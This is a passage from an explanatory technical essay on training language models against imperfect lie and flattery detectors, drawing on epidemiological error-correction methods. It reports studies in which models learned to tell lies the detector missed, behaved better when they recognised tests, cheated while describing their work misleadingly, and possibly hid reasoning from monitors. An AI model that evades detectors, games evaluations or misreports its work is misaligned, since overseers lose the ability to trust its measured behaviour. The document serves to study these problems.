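When the TPR was below about 0.75, models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of responses. If the detector had missed lies at random, half that TPR would have been enough to make lying unprofitable. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic TPRs. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary by the nonprofit FAR.AI, where Cundy and Gleave work, adds that the DPO models' rate reached 65% with the least sensitive detector.

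Cundy and Gleave note that the DPO models lied roughly as often as lies won comparisons. (Their paper puts the lowest possible share of comparisons won by lies at 5%, but the rewards imply 12%.) DPO apparently taught the models how often lies won overall, but not much about which lies escape detection. In GRPO, the model writes eight responses to each prompt and learns which ones the reward model scores higher, so it gets much more direct feedback.

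### Evidence that the misses were predictable

The detector used for labelling almost always missed lies from models trained with GRPO. If misses were random, a detector with a true positive rate of 70% would still have flagged about 70% of these lies. Many of them scored well above truthful responses, so a lower threshold could have caught them, but it would also have flagged more truthful responses.

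The reward model could also distinguish missed lies from caught ones. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a version trained on the exact rewards instead of the comparisons. When the TPR was about 60%, this version correctly identified about 80% of caught lies and 70% of missed ones. These percentages add up to 150, but they would add up to at most 100 if nothing distinguished the two groups, because any tendency to classify lies as missed would apply equally to both. Training with this version also generally led to more lying at a given TPR than training with the reward model trained on comparisons.

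The sudden change around a TPR of 75% is harder to explain. With the more informed reward model, lying rose from about 25% of responses at a TPR of 88% to about 90% at a TPR of 70%, while the share of missed lies that the reward model recognised rose only from 35% to 55%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that that increase alone could have caused such a large jump in lying.

A threshold effect may explain more of it. If the reward model predicts the average reward, a lie gets a higher reward than the truth once its predicted chance of going undetected exceeds two-thirds. As the TPR rises, fewer lies reach this threshold. But one style of lie above the threshold is enough for the trained model to benefit from lying, and GRPO then reinforces that style. A gradual change in the reward model could therefore cause an abrupt change in the trained model's behaviour.

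If misses were random and the TPR was 68%, the truth would receive a higher reward than a lie on average, so weakening the KL penalty should reduce lying. But Cundy and Gleave found that, at this TPR, the rate of lying was as high as 95% with the weakest penalties and as low as 25% with the strongest. The reward model must therefore have scored at least some lies above the truth.

With very weak penalties, the responses also became repetitive and formulaic. At a TPR of about 91%, the penalty's strength mattered much less, probably because the data contained too few missed lies for the reward model to learn what they had in common. At a similar TPR, DPO models lied in less than 10% of responses, however strong the penalty was.

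### Whether the reference model was already deceptive

A rival explanation is that the KL penalty kept the trained model close to a reference model that already lied. The original Llama-3.1-8B lied in 22% of responses, and fine-tuning on the winning responses could have raised this rate because some of them were lies. But Cundy and Gleave reported that the reference model did not learn to lie at a substantial rate, and that its rate barely depended on the TPR.

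In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a somewhat different set-up and found more lying in the reference model. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B at a TPR of 0.7, using two sets of instructions for the language-model judge that identified lies. Each figure comes from 200 responses.

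| Model | Original instructions | Stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 23.5% | 30% |
| Reference model | 39% | 47% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 74% |

The stricter instructions also count misleading omissions as lies. A human annotator agreed with the stricter version in 28 of 33 cases where the two versions disagreed about a response from the final model.

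By either measure, the reference model accounts for much of the final lying, but not for the increase during reinforcement learning. With random misses and a TPR of 0.7, the reward would have favoured honesty, and lying should have fallen below the reference rate. A deceptive reference model also doesn't explain why weaker KL penalties led to more lying in the original study, since a weaker penalty should let the model move further from the reference model.

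### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues applied the method to Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. A fixed KL penalty lets models of different sizes move different distances from the reference model, so the researchers adjusted the penalty during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15. They also used a variant of GRPO.

With a TPR of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. These figures are well above the detector's 1% miss rate, partly because Hollinsworth and colleagues count a lie as undetected if the detector's score is below 0.999, whatever threshold they used during labelling. A lower threshold might have caught some of these lies. The miss rate also describes lies in the dataset, not the new ones that the trained model writes.

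The downward trend was robust in the Llama models only when the true positive rate was at least 0.8, and the largest model was run only once per setting. Cundy and Gleave had seen no clear trend between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Larger models could have become more deceptive, because a better reward model can learn more precisely which lies go undetected. Hollinsworth and colleagues calculated how often a reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest response. For TPRs up to 0.8, larger reward models did this more often. But larger reference models lied less, which appears to have outweighed the reward models' stronger preference for undetected lies.

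Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to separate the two influences with a regression. They predicted each trained model's rate of undetected deception from two variables:

- how strongly its reward model preferred undetected lies to honest responses
- how often its reference model told undetected lies

They ran the regression separately for 14 groups of experiments. Both variables had positive coefficients in every group. In 12 groups, the two standardised coefficients did not differ significantly. In the other two, the reward model's preference clearly mattered more. Some groups were small, and the smallest had only five runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the effects were equal.

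Measurement error could also have affected the comparison. The rates of deception come from 200 prompts and a judge that agreed with a human on 86% of 50 responses. As explained in the section on preference data, a regression can attribute the effect of a badly measured variable to another variable correlated with it. This matters little in all but two of the groups, because the correlation between the two variables was below about 0.5. In one of the two exceptions, the published diagnostics imply a correlation of about 0.77, so noise in the measure of the reference model's lying could have made the reward model look more important there than it was. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that an unmeasured cause, such as model size, could have inflated both coefficients.

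### Detectors trained on other data

A developer without expert labels for the training conversations may have to train the detector on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this with MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict known facts. Detectors trained on MASK kept undetected deception close to the level achieved with DolusChat labels, especially at high TPRs and in larger models, but they flagged many more truthful responses. At a TPR of 0.9, their FPR exceeded 30% for Qwen models, while detectors trained on DolusChat had an FPR below 3% for models larger than 1 billion parameters.

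The same problem arose when the detector learned from other models' responses and then classified the trained model's own responses. At high true positive rates, this detector flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's truthful responses.

Experts correct the false alarms, so a higher FPR mainly adds to their workload. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of responses are lies and the TPR is 0.9. Experts would have to review about 7% of responses if the FPR were 3%, and 33% if it were 30%. When lies are rare, the amount of expert review depends almost entirely on the FPR.

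A cheaper version of the method skips the review and gives every flagged response a reward of −1. False alarms then lower the average reward for the truth to 1 − 2 × FPR. Even with a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.5, the average reward is 0 for the truth and −0.97 for a lie, so training should still favor honesty if errors are random. Hollinsworth and colleagues found about as little undetected deception with this version as with expert review, even when the FPR was roughly 50%. Cundy and Gleave found that the model lied much more in one run at a TPR of 95% than in the others. They suggest that false alarms may have helped the reward model learn how the detector behaves.

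### Spectrum bias

So far, this section has assumed that the detector has a fixed TPR for each style of lie. But developers usually report one TPR for a whole test set, and that number depends on which lies the set contains.

Hollinsworth and colleagues collected lies from two Llama models. The models told most of these lies after being instructed to deceive, but told some without such an instruction. The table compares how well the detectors separated each kind of lie from the truthful response to the same prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

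| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous lies in the test set | 271 of 2,979 | 122 of 2,928 |
| AUC for spontaneous lies, detector trained on the model's own responses | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| AUC for spontaneous lies, detector trained on other models' responses | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Spontaneous lies flagged | 9% | 2% |

The detector's AUC on instructed lies was between 0.90 and 1.00. Pooling instructed and spontaneous lies gave an AUC of 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one, which hid the detector's weakness on spontaneous lies.

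Medical researchers call this kind of variation a spectrum effect. It leads to spectrum bias when someone measures a test's accuracy on one mix of patients and assumes it holds for another. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* traces the idea to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed in 1978 that a test's sensitivity and specificity can vary with the severity and location of a disease. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* notes that researchers often recruit patients who come to a clinic with symptoms, and these patients tend to have more bacteria for a test to find. The test's sensitivity may therefore fall substantially when health workers use it to screen a community.

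Instructed lies resemble the patients with symptoms. They are easy to collect, and detectors do well on them because they are often blatant. The spontaneous lies in the Llama test set were subtler and misled mainly through omissions, euphemisms or selective emphasis. Some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't consider the low detection rates strong evidence that the detector is broken. Some of these responses may not be lies, in which case errors in the gold labels explain part of the low rates.

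The overall TPR is an average of the rates for each kind of lie, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of instructed lies and 9% of spontaneous ones.

| Share of lies that are spontaneous | Overall TPR |
|---|---|
| 9% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.09 |

With the rewards that Cundy and Gleave used, lying would pay on average if more than about 72% of lies were spontaneous, even if the detector's misses were random within each kind. (The 95% is an assumption, and this is an illustrative calculation.)

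The spectrum effect could have contributed to the lying in the original experiment only indirectly, because the detector judged responses in the dataset and not what the trained model wrote. The reward model scored the trained model's responses, and it would have rewarded the subtler lies among them if it treated them like the lies the detector missed in the dataset.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity (TPR) and higher specificity where it is rare. Suppressing a trait could have a similar effect if training removes the obvious cases first. The earlier calculations showed that flags become less reliable as a trait becomes rarer, even at a constant TPR. A falling TPR would reduce their reliability further.

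A more capable model can also change the mix of cases, even if it was never trained against the detector. Gupta and Joshi report that one model-based checker went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a similar problem with lies that models had learned through fine-tuning. They trained 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics, and to deny it when asked. They compared four detectors on these denials and on lies the original models told when prompted. For the three detectors that did not read the model's written reasoning, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so J fell from 0.62–0.70 to between 0 and 0.30. A penalty based on such a detector would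 have little or no effect on trained lies.

One difficulty with this kind of test is that a model trained to make a false statement may come to believe it, or may repeat it without any belief about it. A lie detector that reports no lie is then correct. Cooney and colleagues therefore used models whose written reasoning showed that they knew the truth. This favoured a fourth detector, a judge that reads the reasoning. Its balanced accuracy on the trained lies was 0.82.

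Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code behind an influential lie-detection study, which had reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with an FPR of 1%. After correcting how the code set the threshold, they measured a TPR of 73.2%. Cundy and Gleave, who cite results from the same study as evidence that lie detectors can be highly accurate, recommend a TPR above 90% on the kind of data the developer will use. The 73.2% was measured on different data from the DolusChat experiments, but in those experiments, a TPR of 73% would have been low enough for GRPO to produce a model that lied most of the time.

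## Estimating how much of the trait remains

After training, the developer wants to know how often the model still flatters. The share of replies the detector flags doesn't measure this, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Epidemiologists have a formula that corrects for both, but it requires the detector's error rates on the trained model's replies, and training may have changed them.

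### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in two steps:

1. The flagged replies are the flattering ones that the classifier catches plus the plain ones that it flags by mistake, so flag rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).
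2. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate − FPR) / J.

Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, so J is 0.75. Before training, 20% of replies flatter. The classifier flags 16% of all replies correctly and 4% by mistake, or 20% in total. After training, it flags 6% of replies. The formula puts the remaining flattery at (0.06 − 0.05)/0.75, or 1.3%. Flags have fallen by 70%, but estimated flattery has fallen by 93%, because most of the remaining flags are false alarms.

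When a trait is rare, small errors in the FPR can greatly distort the estimate of how much remains. Suppose the developer measured the TPR on 200 flattering replies and the FPR on 800 plain ones, then ran the classifier on 10,000 replies from the trained model. Using the variance formula in Edwards and colleagues' paper, we calculate a 95% interval for the share of flattering replies that runs from just below zero to 3.4%. About 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the FPR, so classifying another 10,000 replies would barely narrow the interval.

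Edwards and colleagues run into the same difficulty with HIV tests. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive, or 5.3%. The formula lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV.

The formula can also return impossible values. If the classifier flagged only 4% of replies, the estimate would be −1.3%. Unless sampling error explains this, the assumed error rates must be wrong, and here the FPR must have fallen below 5%. But an estimate in the possible range doesn't show that the error rates are right.

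### When training changes the error rates

*From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of epidemic surveillance, states that the formula is unbiased in large samples "under constant test characteristics". Suppose instead that training only makes flattery harder to detect, lowering the TPR from 80% to 10% and leaving the FPR at 5%. J is then 0.05, and a flag rate of 6% means that (0.06 − 0.05)/0.05 = 20% of replies are still flattering.

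| TPR after training | True rate of flattery if the classifier flags 6% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 4% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 7% | 50% |

The developer can't tell from the flag rate which row applies. If the TPR is really 10%, the true reduction is zero, and correcting with the old error rates makes the developer's estimate worse by raising it from 70%, based on the raw flags, to 93%.

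A change in the FPR can mislead the developer too. A model might stop using harmless words that used to cause false alarms. If this lowers the FPR from 5% to 2% and the TPR stays at 80%, a flag rate of 6% means that 5.1% of replies flatter, almost four times the estimate. (These are illustrative calculations.)

In both cases the treatment causes differential error. This happened in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments, where the detector almost always missed the lies of models trained with GRPO. Spectrum bias can also cause differential error, without any exploitation, if training removes the obvious flattery first. Edwards and colleagues recommend using separate error rates for each group in a comparison, which for the developer means measuring the TPR and FPR again on replies from the trained model.

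Nutrition researchers face a similar problem in diet trials. Suppose they counsel half the participants to eat less salt, then ask everyone to report what they ate. The counselled participants have just learned what they should eat, so they may leave salty foods out of their reports. If both groups eat 9 grams of salt a day but the counselled group reports 7, the trial shows a 2-gram reduction that never happened. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because the error arises after participants are assigned to groups. Researchers can check the reports against the sodium in participants' urine, which doesn't depend on what participants remember or admit.

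Participants may also eat better on days when they keep a food diary. Their reports are then accurate but describe unusual days. Language models can have the same problem.

### Evaluation awareness

Some models can detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently when they do. The test result could then misrepresent ordinary use even if every flag is correct. This error is differential if training changes how often the model detects tests.

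Suppose a model flatters in 20% of conversations that it treats as real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10% of test conversations before training and 60% afterwards, measured flattery falls from 18.2% to 9.2%, although the model flatters real users as much as before.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI ran into this problem in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues reported that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that its alignment might be being tested. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it treated the situation as an alignment test and more common if it did not, so they could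 not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the fall.

For test awareness to explain the whole drop in covert actions, the trained model would have to recognise at least 97% of the test cases. This assumes that it never acted covertly in the tests it recognised and otherwise behaved as before. That percentage seems high, but alignment tests can be easy to spot.

A model's awareness of being tested can also grow during training that has nothing to do with the trait. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines an earlier stage of o3's development that aimed only at capabilities and included no training tasks about alignment. During that stage, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

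The same post shows how hard it is to interpret an improvement. In one test, the model has to decide whether to falsify a log that shows values over a limit. Between the end of the capabilities stage and release, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write such reasoning down, and OpenAI could not yet tell which. In another test, which checks whether a model deliberately underperforms, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% and reasoning about graders or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, so more awareness doesn't always come with better behaviour.

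### Measuring awareness

The available measures of awareness are noisy, which makes it harder for a developer to correct for awareness in the way they would correct for the detector's error rates.

Many models can recognise tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from 413 evaluations and 333 real interactions and asked them to tell the two apart. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. This measures whether a model can recognise tests when prompted, not whether it thinks about them unprompted.

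Counting how often models mention a test has the opposite weakness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared recognition and mention in six open-weight models. Linear probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in every model, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the probe's score and a judge's rating of the answer never exceeded 0.19.

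We can't tell from the weak correlation which measure is at fault. Two noisy measures of the same thing correlate weakly even if each captures part of it. All the prompts in this comparison also came from one honesty benchmark, so awareness may have varied little across them. Still, a low rate of verbalised awareness is poor evidence that a model mistakes a test for real use.

Heidari and colleagues also compared stages of training for one model, Olmo3-32B. The share of answers with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. If awareness affects behaviour, differences between these stages on the same test would combine any change in the trait with the effect of the change in awareness.

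Reports on commercial models raise the same difficulty. Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but also significantly more verbalised evaluation awareness than in earlier models. It describes Mythos 5's evaluation awareness as significant and not always verbalised. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found verbalised awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention them less. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model verbalised awareness so often.

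Anthropic has a more direct measure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge rates whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of transcripts met this standard, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. It adds that the system card gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without this, a reader can't adjust the reported rates of misbehaviour.

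### Whether tests make models look better or worse

A simple way to estimate the effect is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this by adding a line to an environment that tempts models to cheat, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some runs without the line, the true gap between aware and unaware behaviour is larger than 27 points. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

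The post also describes how the gold label can be wrong. Fable 5.2 cheated rarely on most of the benchmark, and its descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, so peralice at first took the remaining flags for grader errors. On closer inspection, the numbers in the descriptions didn't match those in the code. A reviewer who relied on the descriptions would have marked correct flags as false alarms and underestimated how often the model cheated.

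Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective substantially improved its results, and telling it a false objective worsened them.

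A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that the model always behaves worse in real use than in tests. The effect of awareness may depend on what the model predicts the test will reward. For example, if a model predicts that a test will reward agreeing with the user, detecting the test could make it flatter more.

One alternative is to make the test resemble real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, uses de-identified conversations from a recent model to simulate how a new model would behave. Some signs of artificiality may remain. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the latest messages in real transcripts and found that models' judgements of whether a transcript was a test still depended partly on which model had written it.

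### Checking only the flagged replies

To save money, a developer may ask people to check only the replies that the classifier flags. The checks then show what share of flags are correct, known as precision or positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula:

precision = TPR × true rate / flag rate.

Precision depends on both the TPR and the true rate, so precision alone isn't enough to determine either. The table shows two possible results for 10,000 replies from a trained model.

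| | Classifier still works | Classifier misses most flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering, flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Plain, flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Flattering, not flagged | 50 | 1,800 |
| Plain, not flagged | 9,350 | 7,600 |
| True rate of flattery | 2.5% | 20% |
| TPR | 80% | 10% |
| FPR | 4.1% | 5% |

The flag rate is 6% and the precision is 33% in both columns. Someone who reads all 600 flagged replies learns that at least 2% of all replies are flattering, but can't tell whether the classifier missed 50 flattering replies or 1,800. The developer could distinguish the two cases by knowing the exact FPR, but the two values differ by less than a percentage point.

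Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It often arises because doctors order a biopsy or another definitive test mainly for patients whose first test was positive. If a study counts only patients who had the definitive test, the first test's sensitivity looks too high.

Checking a few unflagged replies helps, but the developer has to weight them correctly. In the right-hand column, suppose reviewers check all 600 flagged replies and a random one in 20 of the rest. They find 200 flattering replies among the flagged ones and about 90 among the others. Pooling these gives an apparent TPR of 200/290, or 69%. Each of the 90 stands for 20 replies, so the correct calculation is 200/(200 + 1,800), or 10%. This works only if the reviewers choose unflagged replies at random and not, for instance, because a user complained. (These are illustrative calculations.)

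Some published rates are minimums because they leave out cases that a monitor missed. OpenAI looked for reasoning about grading or oversight in real use and reports the share of cases that a monitor flagged and reviewers then confirmed. This share was about 0.01% of conversations in a sample from its coding agent and about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

The same selection can affect test sets. OpenAI notes that developers turn misbehaviour caught in deployment into new evaluations and then improve models against them. A detector tested only on cases it caught will appear to have a TPR near 100%, and a model can improve on those cases without improving on the ones the detector missed.

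### A noisy score as a control and as an outcome

A detector too noisy to correct for a trait may still be good enough to show that the trait is present. Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2019) argue this in *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left than on the Right*. The title refers to the two sides of a regression equation, with the outcome on the left and the control variables on the right.

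Take the earlier example of a developer who finds that users approve of confident replies but suspects that flattery explains the link. The developer can use a noisy flattery score in two ways:

- As a control: add the score to the regression of approval on tone, and see whether the coefficient on tone changes.
- As an outcome: regress the score on tone, and see whether confident replies score higher. Pei and colleagues call this a balancing test.

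In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5 between flattery and tone and a reliability of 0.43, the first test lowers the coefficient on tone only from 0.50 to 0.32. In the second test, the slope stays at 0.50, though the error makes it less precise.

The first test is weaker even without measurement error, because it has to establish two things: that flattery varies with tone and that flattery affects approval. For large samples, Pei and colleagues derive

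1/t²(control) = 1/t²(tone and score) + 1/t²(score and approval),

where each t is an estimate divided by its standard error. If the score's link with tone has t = 4 and its link with approval has t = 2, the control test has t = 1.8. It would just miss the usual 5% level, although the balancing test leaves little doubt that confident replies score higher for flattery.

In calculations for samples of 100, both tests worked about equally well when the confounder was measured without error. When error made up 85% of the relevant variance in its measure, the control test detected confounding at most 65% of the time, while the balancing test detected strong confounding almost every time.

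Their real example is the effect of schooling on wages among 1,773 American men. An extra year of schooling went with about 6% higher hourly pay. Adding the mother's education, whether the home had a library card, and the man's height changed this estimate by at most 0.2 percentage points, and no change was significant at the 5% level. But the three background measures together clearly varied with schooling when Pei and colleagues made each one the outcome. For example, each extra year of schooling went with 0.25 more years of education for the mother. The measures were good enough to detect the influence of family background but too crude to remove it, so the small changes in the wage estimate don't show that family background leaves it undistorted.

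Using a yes-or-no flag with errors as the outcome shrinks the slope by a factor of J, whereas classical error in a score does not shrink it. Random errors in the flag still can't create a difference where none exists. Pei and colleagues simulated error that shrinks differences in this way and found that it narrowed the gap between the two tests. The balancing test remained stronger in their simulations, though this isn't guaranteed.

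The balancing test can show that preferred replies flatter more, but the developer still has to decide what to do about the preference data. With many background variables, the control test can also be more practical than the balancing test because it combines them into one comparison.

### Keeping a detector out of training

This result gives some support for using a noisy detector only for evaluation. If the detector were used to correct a reward model, its random errors would leave much of flattery's influence in place. When it is used to compare flag rates, the same errors only shrink the measured difference or make it less precise, and a larger sample can restore the precision.

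The support is limited in two ways. First, Pei and colleagues compare two uses of a score in a regression, and neither resembles a penalty. A penalty only has to make flattery lose more reward than it gains, not remove all of a confounder's influence, and a fairly noisy flag can do that if J > b/k. Second, the balancing test assumes that the score's errors are unrelated to the variable under test. When that variable is training, a detector that guided the training is especially likely to violate the assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't justify trusting such a detector afterwards, and a developer needs other evidence that a detector kept out of training still works.

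The stronger reason to keep a detector out of training is that training against a detector can teach the model to evade it. OpenAI warns that training against a model's written reasoning or against probes may make the model better at avoiding detection. It argues that developers need a trusted measure to tell whether a method has eliminated unwanted reasoning or only made it harder to detect. While models' written reasoning is still readable, OpenAI uses it to validate other detection methods.

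A developer who reserves a detector for an independent check can't also use it to strengthen the penalty. Suppose the developer has two detectors, each with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, whose errors are independent and random. Penalising replies that either one flags gives a TPR of 96%, an FPR of 10% and a J of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for one detector. With the earlier settings (b = 1, k = 2, β = 0.5 and a reference rate of 20%), flattery would settle at 5.5% with both detectors and 8.4% with one, so reserving the second detector would leave flattery about three percentage points higher.

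The check's usefulness depends on whether the reserved detector misses the same replies as the training detector. Suppose the training detector's TPR has fallen to 10% and 20% of replies are still flattering. The table shows what the developer would conclude from the reserved detector's results if they used its old error rates.

| Reserved detector's TPR after training | Replies flagged | Estimated flattery |
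|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 12% | 9% |
| 10% | 6% | 1.3% |

If the two detectors give very different estimates, the developer knows that something has changed. But if both estimates are 1.3%, they may be equally wrong. These calculations are illustrative. In the reward-hacking experiments by Wong and colleagues, judges not used in training shared most of the training judge's loss of accuracy, which is closer to the bottom row than the top.

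A reserved detector should therefore work differently from the training detector, for example by reading activations instead of text. This may not be enough, because a detector can also fail on kinds of behaviour missing from its training data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on some types of lie and tested them on others. Access to more of the model's internal layers did not always help with the unfamiliar types, although larger detectors did better.

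The case for training on a detector is strongest when its errors are close to random, the trait earns little reward, and the developer has some other way to check the result. A detector reserved for measurement affects flattery only if the developer acts on its results, by choosing among models or adjusting the training. Even then, its influence is much weaker than a penalty's. Choosing the best of ten trained models conveys at most 3.3 bits of information about the detector (the base-2 logarithm of 10), while yes-or-no verdicts on 10,000 training replies can convey up to 10,000 bits. But a developer who keeps revising the training until the reserved detector measures a low rate is gradually training on that detector too.

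## Corrections and what each one needs

If a detector's errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, simple arithmetic can undo their average effect. The corrections below each require different information in addition to the detector's flags, and training can break each one in a different way.

| Correction | What the developer needs | How training can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by J | TPR and FPR | The model finds a style the detector misses, or the error rates change |
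| Calibrating the score | Gold labels on a random sample | The trait becomes rarer, or the replies change in other ways |
| Prediction-powered inference | Gold labels on a random sample of the current model's replies | The developer reuses labels from an earlier model |
| Combining detectors | Several detectors with independent errors | The model finds replies that all of them misjudge |
| Bounds and sensitivity analysis | A plausible range for the error rates | The true rates leave that range |

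### Known error rates

The expected flag is FPR + J × D, so the developer can recover D on average by reversing the two steps:

corrected flag = (flag − FPR) / J.

With the example classifier (TPR 0.80, FPR 0.10), the corrected flag is 0.90/0.70 = 1.29 for a flagged reply and −0.10/0.70 = −0.14 for an unflagged one. The corrected flags then average 1 for flattering replies and 0 for plain ones.

Dividing by J leaves each verdict as uncertain as before and multiplies the variance by 1/J², which is 2.8 at J = 0.6 and 25 at J = 0.2.

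In reinforcement learning, comparing each reward with the group's average already removes the FPR, so only dividing by J matters. This turns a penalty of k into k/J, so flattery lowers the reward by k on average, as it would with a perfect detector. A developer could get the same result by choosing a larger k, and needs J only to work out how much larger.

The correction fails if the model can exploit the classifier's errors. In the earlier example, the classifier had a J of 0.85 for gushing flattery, 0.10 for mild flattery, and 0.70 overall. Dividing by 0.70 turns a penalty of 2 into an average penalty of 2.43 for gushing flattery and 0.29 for mild flattery. If flattery adds 1 to the reward, mild flattery still scores 0.71 more than a plain reply.

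### From corrected losses to corrected preferences

Natarajan and colleagues introduced this correction in 2013 for classifiers that learn from noisy labels. They corrected the loss, the quantity that training minimises, instead of the label. In the form given in *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), the loss on a flagged reply becomes

[(1 − FPR) × loss if flattering − (1 − TPR) × loss if plain] / J.

For the example classifier, this is 1.29 times the first loss minus 0.29 times the second. The result equals the loss on the true labels when averaged over random errors. *Peer Loss Functions* calls the need to know the error rates a bottleneck in practice.

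*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends the method to any number of categories by inverting the matrix of error rates. The corrected loss can be negative. Mixing the matrix with one that represents no errors corrects less but adds less noise.

The same formula works for preference labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a robust version of DPO for labels that are reversed with probability ε:

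[(1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss with the labels swapped] / (1 − 2ε).

The denominator is J for this symmetric kind of error. The guide suggests that an ε between 0.05 and 0.2 covers most human annotation.

A single error rate for the whole dataset is often unrealistic because some comparisons are much harder than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate flip probability for each example. An example with a flip probability of 0.5 gets no weight, and above 0.5 the update can reverse direction. The weights also depend on the model's confidence, so when the model is confident but wrong, the method may discount labels that would have corrected it.

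Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate both error rates for each reply with the help of a few gold labels. Their method has three steps:

1. A small network guesses the two error rates for each reply, and the formula for the corrected flag turns its noisy label into an estimate of the true one.
2. The method compares these estimates with the gold labels on similar replies, and adjusts the network until the two sets match as closely as possible.
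3. The reward model then trains on the corrected loss, using each reply's own error rates.

Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is unbiased if the estimated rates are right and J is above zero for every reply. They report that the method beats earlier ones and improves the policy trained on the resulting reward model. But reweighting can't help if a detector misses some style of flattery entirely, because its flags on that style contain no information. A J of 0.10 is above zero but still multiplies the variance by 100.

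### Results in reinforcement learning

El Mansouri and colleagues applied the correction to rewards. They first flipped rewards at random with known probabilities. At J = 0.3, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.2% to 68.3%, about halfway to the 74.3% it reached with correct rewards. They then used two real reward models and estimated the error rates from labelled examples. These runs used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

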